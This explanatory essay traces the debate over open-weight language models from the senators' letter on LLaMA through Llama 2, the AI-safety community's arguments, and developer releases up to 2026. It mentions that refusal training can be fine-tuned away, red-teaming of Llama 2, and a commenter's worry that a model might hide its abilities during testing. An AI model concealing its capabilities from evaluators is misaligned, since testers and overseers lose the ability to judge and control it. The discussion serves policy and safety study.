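The senators were less careful elsewhere in the letter. They reported that ChatGPT refused to write a note from someone posing as the recipient's son and claiming to need money, while LLaMA wrote it. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to refuse such requests, and LLaMA was a base model with no such training. The comparison shows that Meta had distributed a model without safeguards, but not that LLaMA was unusually dangerous. Other base models that anyone could download, such as BLOOM, also lacked this training, and such a note isn't hard to write without AI.

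The senators also wrote that people had used Stable Diffusion to make pornographic deepfakes of real people, "which disproportionately feature women 96% of the time". They cited a Fast Company article, but its title gives 96% as the share of deepfake videos that are porn. The number comes from *The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019), which counted 14,678 deepfake videos online and found that 96% were pornographic. Women were the subjects of all the videos it analysed on the five main deepfake pornography sites, as IEEE Spectrum's *World's First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web* also reported. The senators' figure therefore understated how far this abuse targeted women, and it could not describe Stable Diffusion, which came out three years after the count.

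The senators' main fear was that people would keep distributing a model's weights after its developer withdrew them. Ajder and colleagues had better evidence for this. In June 2019 an app called DeepNude, which produced fake nude pictures from photographs of clothed women, drew so much traffic that its website went down. Its creators then withdrew it, but other people repackaged the software and kept distributing it, and two new services offered versions they said were improved.

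The letter gave little evidence about LLaMA itself. Three months after the leak, the senators cited people using it to write Tinder profiles and automate their chats with matches, and Stanford's withdrawal of the Alpaca chatbot over false and troubling answers. The headline they cited for Alpaca's withdrawal also gave rising costs as a reason. Their examples of malware, phishing and fraud came from ChatGPT, a closed model. The lack of such examples for LLaMA fits Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, although three months is a short time and criminals usually hide their methods.

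### Replies to the letter

Several people in industry and academia told VentureBeat that the letter threatened open-source AI. Christopher Manning, director of Stanford's AI lab, said the release was "not an unacceptable risk". He wanted rules for AI developers, but generally preferred regulating how people use a technology to restricting access to it. He argued that LLaMA was smaller and less capable than the best closed models, and not dramatically bigger than EleutherAI's open 20-billion-parameter model. The comparison with EleutherAI is misleading, because LLaMA was meant to show that a well-trained small model could match a larger one. Judged by size alone, LLaMA's 13-billion-parameter version would have looked less capable than EleutherAI's model.

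Manning was more convincing when he said that other models would have spread anyway. A research institute backed by the United Arab Emirates had just released Falcon, a 40-billion-parameter model that he considered better than LLaMA, and the Senate had no obvious way to stop it. But Falcon came out after LLaMA leaked, so for a time the leak gave people something they could not get elsewhere.

Vipul Ved Prakash said spammers would not bother with language models because they had cheaper ways to write messages. He knew the spam business from helping to create a widely used anti-spam system, but he also had a stake in open models, since his company, Together, was helping to build an open replica of LLaMA. Steven Weber, a Berkeley professor, suspected that Microsoft was acting through OpenAI to discredit a competitor, as it had once attacked Linux. He offered no evidence that either company had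 influenced the letter, and the senators had warned about entrenching large companies.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thought the letter worked as a threat, because Congress could discourage open releases by putting pressure on companies without passing a law. The next day, Senator Josh Hawley's office published *Hawley Announces Guiding Principles for Future AI Legislation* (2023), which gave that worry some support. Hawley wanted to let individuals sue AI companies for harm and to require anyone developing generative AI models to obtain a licence. He did not mention open weights, but a licensing rule that broad would cover a volunteer group like EleutherAI as well as Meta. Large companies could meet its costs more easily, which is hard to reconcile with the letter's concern about competition.

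Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat, but at a company meeting that week he reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science. Six weeks after the senators' letter, Meta released Llama 2, which was more capable than LLaMA and had fewer restrictions on who could obtain it.

### Llama 2

On 18 July 2023 Meta published Llama 2 in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Each came as a base model and as a chat version trained to follow instructions. Meta no longer restricted the models to researchers, and businesses could use them free of charge. Ghaffary reported that some technologists considered Llama 2 comparable to ChatGPT.

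Meta's paper on Llama 2 describes much more safety work than the company had done for LLaMA. Staff wrote examples of safe answers to hostile requests and trained the chat models on them. They then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for answers that score well, and used a separate model to score safety. In a third step, they told the model to act as a safe and responsible assistant, collected its answers, and trained it to give similar answers without that instruction.

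Over 350 people, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and civil rights, red-teamed Llama 2, meaning they deliberately attacked the models to find faults. Meta used what they found to retrain the models, and successful attacks on the 7-billion-parameter version fell from 1.8 to 0.45 per person per hour. Some tests covered help with nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and Meta described those findings as marginal. Meta delayed the release of the 34-billion-parameter version because it had not had enough time for red-teaming.

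The table sets the senators' questions, which were about LLaMA, against what Meta did and published for Llama 2.

| What the senators asked | What Meta did or published |
|---|---|
| How Meta assessed and guarded against a leak, and what it did afterwards | Nothing on the LLaMA leak |
| How it trained the model to prevent abuse | Safety training, for the chat versions only |
| Whether it had changed its sharing policy | Opened access to businesses and the public |
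| Whether it had considered an API or other limited access | General arguments for openness |
| When it would withhold a model | No stated rule, but a delay for the 34-billion version |
| Whether it would publish documentation like OpenAI's for GPT-4 | A detailed paper with safety results |
| Whether it had trained on customers' data | None from Meta's products in Llama 2's training data |

Meta did best on the questions about training and documentation, but it did not resolve the senators' main objection. The chat versions could refuse to write the fake note from a son, but Meta also published the base versions, which were not trained to refuse. AI safety researchers soon showed that anyone with the weights could also fine-tune the refusals away. Meta still had no way to recall a faulty model.

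Zuckerberg argued that openness speeds up innovation and makes software safer, because more people can find and fix problems. The senators had accepted much of this in June. The safety argument is stronger for ordinary software, whose users usually want the fixed version, than for a model that helps criminals, who will keep using the old one. Meta also had commercial reasons for openness. Clark had written after the leak that the company was using open access to distinguish itself from its rivals, and the senators noted that its chief AI scientist had called open models key to its commercial success. Meta earned its money from advertising, so giving a model away cost it less than it would have cost OpenAI, which sold access to its models.

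Many reports called the release open source, including *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta's A.I. models open source* (Confino, 2023). Within days, the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition, objected that the licence didn't qualify because it excluded some users and uses. Companies whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 2 came out needed separate permission from Meta, a requirement that affected only Meta's largest competitors. The licence also prohibited using the model's output to improve a rival language model. A separate policy banned uses such as fraud, spam, disinformation, malware and weapons development.

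That policy filled some gaps in BLOOM's list of forbidden uses. It was also clearer who could enforce it, since Meta owned the model and had many lawyers. But Meta, like BigScience, couldn't monitor what people did on their own computers, and the person who leaked LLaMA had already ignored Meta's terms.

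## How the AI safety community divided over open weights (2023–2026)

The AI safety community broadly accepted that anyone with Llama 2's weights could cheaply remove its safety training. Its members disagreed about how much this mattered, and they argued mostly about models that did not exist yet.

### The case for restricting the most capable models

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, argued that some models likely to appear soon would be too dangerous to publish, at least at first. Many of them worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group. They accepted that open release had done substantial net good so far, and that existing models arguably did not pose the most extreme risks. They worried about models that match or beat people at a broad range of mental tasks and might help someone build a biological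 weapon or attack critical infrastructure.

Publishing the code of ordinary software tends to help defenders more than attackers, but Seger and colleagues expected the balance to tip towards attackers as models improved. Someone with the weights can disable the safeguards and also train the model in new, dangerous skills. Flaws in a model also take a lot of time and money to study and often have no simple fix.

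They proposed other ways to get the benefits of openness. Developers could release models in stages, give researchers and auditors the access their work needs, and give the public more say in how companies build and govern AI. Where the stakes were high enough, governments would enforce safety rules through liability, licences or fines.

Campaigners made the case more bluntly. In *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation (Sept 29, San Francisco)*, Elmore (2023) called on people to gather at Meta's office and demand that it stop publishing weights. DailyAI reported that a banner at the protest read "Don't open source doomsday."

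Elmore's announcement described Meta's existing models as "fundamentally unsafe". Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, objected in the comments. He expected the Llama models released so far to do significantly more good than harm, and he wanted the protest to target future releases. He feared that false alarms about present models would discredit later warnings about dangerous ones. Forum readers gave his comment 125 points and the announcement 114. Elmore replied that the models were already unsafe and that later ones would be worse. She did withdraw a complaint that Llama 2 wasn't truly open source, which was an odd complaint to make while demanding less openness.

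Some people who planned to attend agreed with Ngo about current models. Matthew Barnett wrote that he did not think the Llama models were dangerous and that he was "vaguely against" trying to stop AI development. He planned to go because he thought that if Meta kept publishing its models, it would eventually release one that terrorists could use.

### Openness as a safety measure

In October 2023 Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, published the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which more than 1,800 people signed. It conceded that people can abuse open models, but pointed out that they abuse proprietary technology too, and argued that public scrutiny makes technology safer. It also argued that openness would let independent researchers study the risks, give regulators better tools for monitoring large systems, and allow new companies to compete. The signatories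 included Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, and Aaron Gokaslan, who had helped replicate GPT-2 in 2019.

The statement called it naive to think that tight proprietary control is the only way to prevent large-scale harm, but Seger and colleagues had not claimed that. They also wanted outside scrutiny, and proposed ways to get it without releasing the weights to everyone. The statement relied on the history of technology in general, and did not answer the argument that a published model is much harder to fix than published software.

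Stella Biderman, EleutherAI's director, told a Senate forum in *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem* that the safety filters on commercial models were much better at making them look safe than at making them safe. She said that people could easily get round the filters and that outsiders had trouble studying the underlying problems. Companies, she added, regularly suspended the accounts of researchers who tested the limits of their models.

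That last point is a good reply to Seger and colleagues, because their alternatives rely on companies giving access to people who may embarrass those companies. Biderman gave the example of Minerva, a mathematics model that Google announced in 2022 but did not let mathematicians use. Academics who helped build a second system on top of it lost access when the project ended. EleutherAI was reproducing Minerva so that others could work with it.

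Her point about filters is weaker, because a company can still close an abuser's account when its filter fails. Several of the benefits she described also require more than the weights. To find out whether a model copied someone's writing, for example, a researcher has to see the training data, and she complained that even companies that published their models kept that data secret.

### Judging by marginal risk

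*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) tried to make the dispute easier to settle with evidence. It proposed judging open weights by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add beyond that of closed models, web searches and other existing tools. At least nine of the 25 authors had signed Mozilla's statement, so the group was not neutral, but its method doesn't assume that the marginal risk is small.

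Kapoor and colleagues used the six-step method to score seven earlier studies of misuse. One was Julian Hazell's 2023 study of spear phishing, the use of fraudulent emails written for a particular victim. Hazell was also one of Seger's co-authors.

| Step | The question for phishing | What they found in Hazell's study |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who would send the emails, and how? | Clear: low-skilled scammers who leave the writing to a model |
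| Existing risk | How much harm does phishing already do? | Partial: examples, but no broader estimate |
| Existing defences | How well do email services and operating systems stop it? | Missing: a brief discussion with little on effectiveness |
| Marginal risk | How would open models get past those defences? | Missing |
| New defences | Could defenders adapt? | Partial: some ideas, but no analysis of how robust they are |
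| Assumptions | What would make the analysis wrong? | Missing |

A made-up example shows why the middle steps matter. If a scammer sends 1,000 emails and filters stop 99% of them, 10 arrive. If a model lets the scammer send 10,000 emails of the same quality, 100 arrive. Better filters that stop 99.9% would bring the number back to 10. Only the emails that the scammer could not have produced with a closed model or by hand can be attributed to open weights.

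Kapoor and colleagues found gaps in six of the seven studies. These gaps left the studies insufficient to show that open models had made society less safe, though Kapoor and colleagues stressed that this did not make them wrong. In their own analysis of two risks, they judged the marginal risk of open models to be low for software that searches for security flaws, but considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because people had already used open image models to make vast numbers of them and defences looked hard to build.

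Kapoor and colleagues also applied their method to Seger and colleagues' discussion of malicious software. They found no evidence that open models had contributed to any attack, and no comparison with closed models or the internet. This is a fair criticism of any claim about 2023, but Seger and colleagues were mainly making a forecast about future models, which couldn't have caused incidents yet. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that their method leaves out risks nobody has thought of, and that it isn't enough to decide whether to release a model because it doesn't weigh benefits against harms. They also set aside scenarios in which AI takes over, which many people in the safety community feared most.

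They gave flaw-finding tools a low rating because they assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. That assumption was reasonable in early 2024, but the rating gives little guidance about models that are much better at hacking.

The US government took a similar line. President Biden had ordered the Commerce Department to report on open weights, and during the consultation Mozilla (2024) and the Center for Democracy and Technology urged "great caution" about regulating them. In July 2024 the department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, which recommended that the government impose no restrictions for the time being, but collect evidence of marginal risk and be ready to act on it.

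### Support for present models and opposition to later ones

Many people in the safety community wanted developers to keep releasing models up to some level of danger and then stop. Even Malo Bourgon, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the groups most pessimistic about advanced AI, supported releasing many models. According to openparliament.ca, he told a Canadian parliamentary committee that developers should open-source every model they can that does not carry risks such as helping someone make an unprecedented bioweapon.

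*Some thoughts on open-source AI*, a thread posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposed that open models should ideally trail closed ones by a year or two so that people could prepare. If open models looked likely to catch up, developers would have to let defenders use a new model for a fixed period before publishing its weights. The gap is now well under a year on most measures, so the thread's reasoning supports a waiting period more strongly than it did when open models were further behind.

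Greenblatt (2025), in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, set the limit much higher. He considered models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons, and guessed that publishing their weights would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation. Most of those deaths came from an increase of somewhat more than 0.1% in the yearly chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he said had killed about 30 million people. An increase of exactly 0.1% would give 30,000 deaths, so a total of 100,000 would require an increase of about 0.33% or some pandemics deadlier than COVID. He called the estimate quite uncertain.

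Even so, he advised people worried about AI takeover not to campaign against releasing such models. Open weights let researchers outside the companies study how to keep AI under control, and they make the public more aware of what AI can do. He put the chance of AI takeover at roughly 30%, and expected takeover and other AI risks to kill perhaps 20% of humanity on average, or about 1.6 billion people. On his figures, a year of open release would prevent as many expected deaths as it caused if it cut the larger risk by one part in 16,000.

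Given Greenblatt's assumptions, that calculation easily supports his conclusion, but somebody who thinks takeover unlikely would reject it. Nobody can measure an effect of one part in 16,000, or even be sure of its direction. Greenblatt acknowledged that open weights might also increase the larger risk by helping outsiders build more powerful AI. He stopped short of campaigning for release, which he called "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit. He also said the case for open weights would be much weaker if companies gave safety researchers better access, a measure Seger and colleagues had proposed.

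Greenblatt expected open release to become harmful once models could either speed up AI research substantially, perhaps making algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast, or copy themselves and survive without human help. He was not persuaded that people should oppose earlier releases to set a precedent. Buck Shlegeris had used that argument in 2019 to talk Connor Leahy out of publishing a copy of GPT-2, and by 2025 Shlegeris ran Redwood Research, where Greenblatt worked. Greenblatt thought campaigning against earlier releases would mean a big fight for a doubtful gain, and that the campaigners would only half believe in what they were demanding.

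A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* disagreed, arguing that a dangerous model might hide its abilities during testing and the developer might then publish it without knowing what it could do. The commenter thought some people should object in advance so that others would trust them after things went wrong.

### What developers did from 2024 to 2026

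In its comment to the Commerce Department's consultation, OpenAI praised open weights for helping academics study models and letting people run them on their own devices. At the time, it had released weights for image and speech models, but not for any language model since GPT-2. In August 2025 it released the weights of gpt-oss, a language model, in versions with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters.

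Before release, OpenAI tested how dangerous a malicious user could make the model, as Seger and colleagues had recommended. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. These versions did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its threshold for high risk. They were at most slightly more capable in biology than other open models. This was much better evidence than OpenAI had for GPT-2, though the comparison with other open models has the same moving baseline as the GPT-2 studies.

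Meta became more guarded about open releases. In December 2024, Meta vice president Manohar Paluri told a conference that it was "ridiculous" to imagine a world where AI was available only through an API (Fortune, 2024). In July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that more powerful AI would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. Protesters had asked for roughly that in 2023. Zuckerberg did not say where the limit would be, and a company that hopes to sell its best model also has commercial reasons not to release its weights.

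Meta still defended open weights in public. In July 2026 it joined Nvidia and Microsoft in signing an open letter against premature restrictions. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were missing, but OpenAI added its name within about a day. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) reported 32 signatories. They admitted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that developers can't control a model after release. But they argued that defenders needed models of comparable ability because attackers were increasingly using advanced AI.

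Defenders need good models, but many could use closed ones through an API. Open weights help most when a defender can't send sensitive data to another company or wants to adapt the model. Some signatories also had money at stake, most obviously Nvidia, which sells the chips that open models run on.

Moonshot tried to make an open model less useful to attackers. The Next Web reported in October 2026, in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, that the company had removed material on cyberattacks from the model's training. According to the article, this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for the previous Kimi model. The removal doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but it reversed only about a sixth of the improvement over the previous model, so the new model was still far better at hacking.

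Greenblatt had recommended the same approach for virology, and guessed that it might cut the risk by half or two-thirds. He warned that a determined user could train the missing knowledge back in. EleutherAI is now developing safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning. It also runs a programme with the safety group FAR.AI on safer training for open-weight models. If such safeguards worked reliably, they would remove one of the main objections to publishing weights.

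### Who changed their minds

Leahy became much less willing to publish models. When he started the company Conjecture in 2022, he said it would not be "publishing ML models by default", though it might make exceptions. He called this "a bit of change" from EleutherAI, but insisted that it had never had a policy of releasing everything and had held back some discoveries because they might be dangerous.

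By 2026 Leahy had stepped down as head of Conjecture and become US director of the campaign group ControlAI. According to the Modern CTO Podcast's summary of his view, the safest course with superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) might be to ban it outright. Such a ban would apply to closed models as much as open ones. Leahy had clearly changed his default position on publication, but his larger change was from building language models to trying to stop companies from building the most powerful ones. His caution about new abilities dated back to at least 2021, when EleutherAI said it would not release a model of truly unprecedented size.

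OpenAI's reversal is a poorer example of a change of mind, because the people at the company changed too. In March 2023 its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, told The Verge that the company had been wrong to share its research so openly. Boucher's *Incoming hot take on this Verge article about someone from OpenAI* quotes Sutskever's prediction that within a few years it would be "completely obvious to everyone that open-sourcing AI is just not wise." Boucher replied that if AI became that powerful, no single company should have exclusive control of it either. Sutskever left in 2024, a year before OpenAI released gpt-oss, so we can't tell from the release whether he had reconsidered.

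Scott Alexander, a writer popular in the safety community, moved towards openness and now calls himself neutral. He had objected to OpenAI's original plan to share its work because he assumed that AI would consist of clever algorithms and that anyone who obtained one could become a leading lab. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, which he wrote for Astral Codex Ten in August 2026, he explains that he had not foreseen how much computing power AI would need. Someone who downloads a model today can use it but can't easily build a better one.

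Alexander also wrote that most AI safety organisations had stayed quietly neutral, and that he knew of none that made open weights a main focus of its campaigning. Some backed policies that would restrict open models, but presented the restriction as a side effect. Anthropic, which had not signed the July letter, said it supported open models without dangerous capabilities. Alexander found this ambiguous because the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year.

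His own reason for staying neutral is political. He thinks governments resist preparing for disasters and then overreact to the first one, so a serious crime committed with an open model would bring a ban long before criminals could wreck the internet. He would rather save the community's influence for preventing AI takeover, which might come without warning. He applies the same reasoning to bioterrorism, because AI should make attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly. He concedes that a small attack may not come first as a warning, because such attacks are rare and AI is progressing fast.

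If a ban passed after the first attack, copies of the model used in the attack would also remain on thousands of computers, along with any other models developers had released by then. Alexander's approach therefore works only if the first disaster comes from a model that is safe enough to leave in circulation.
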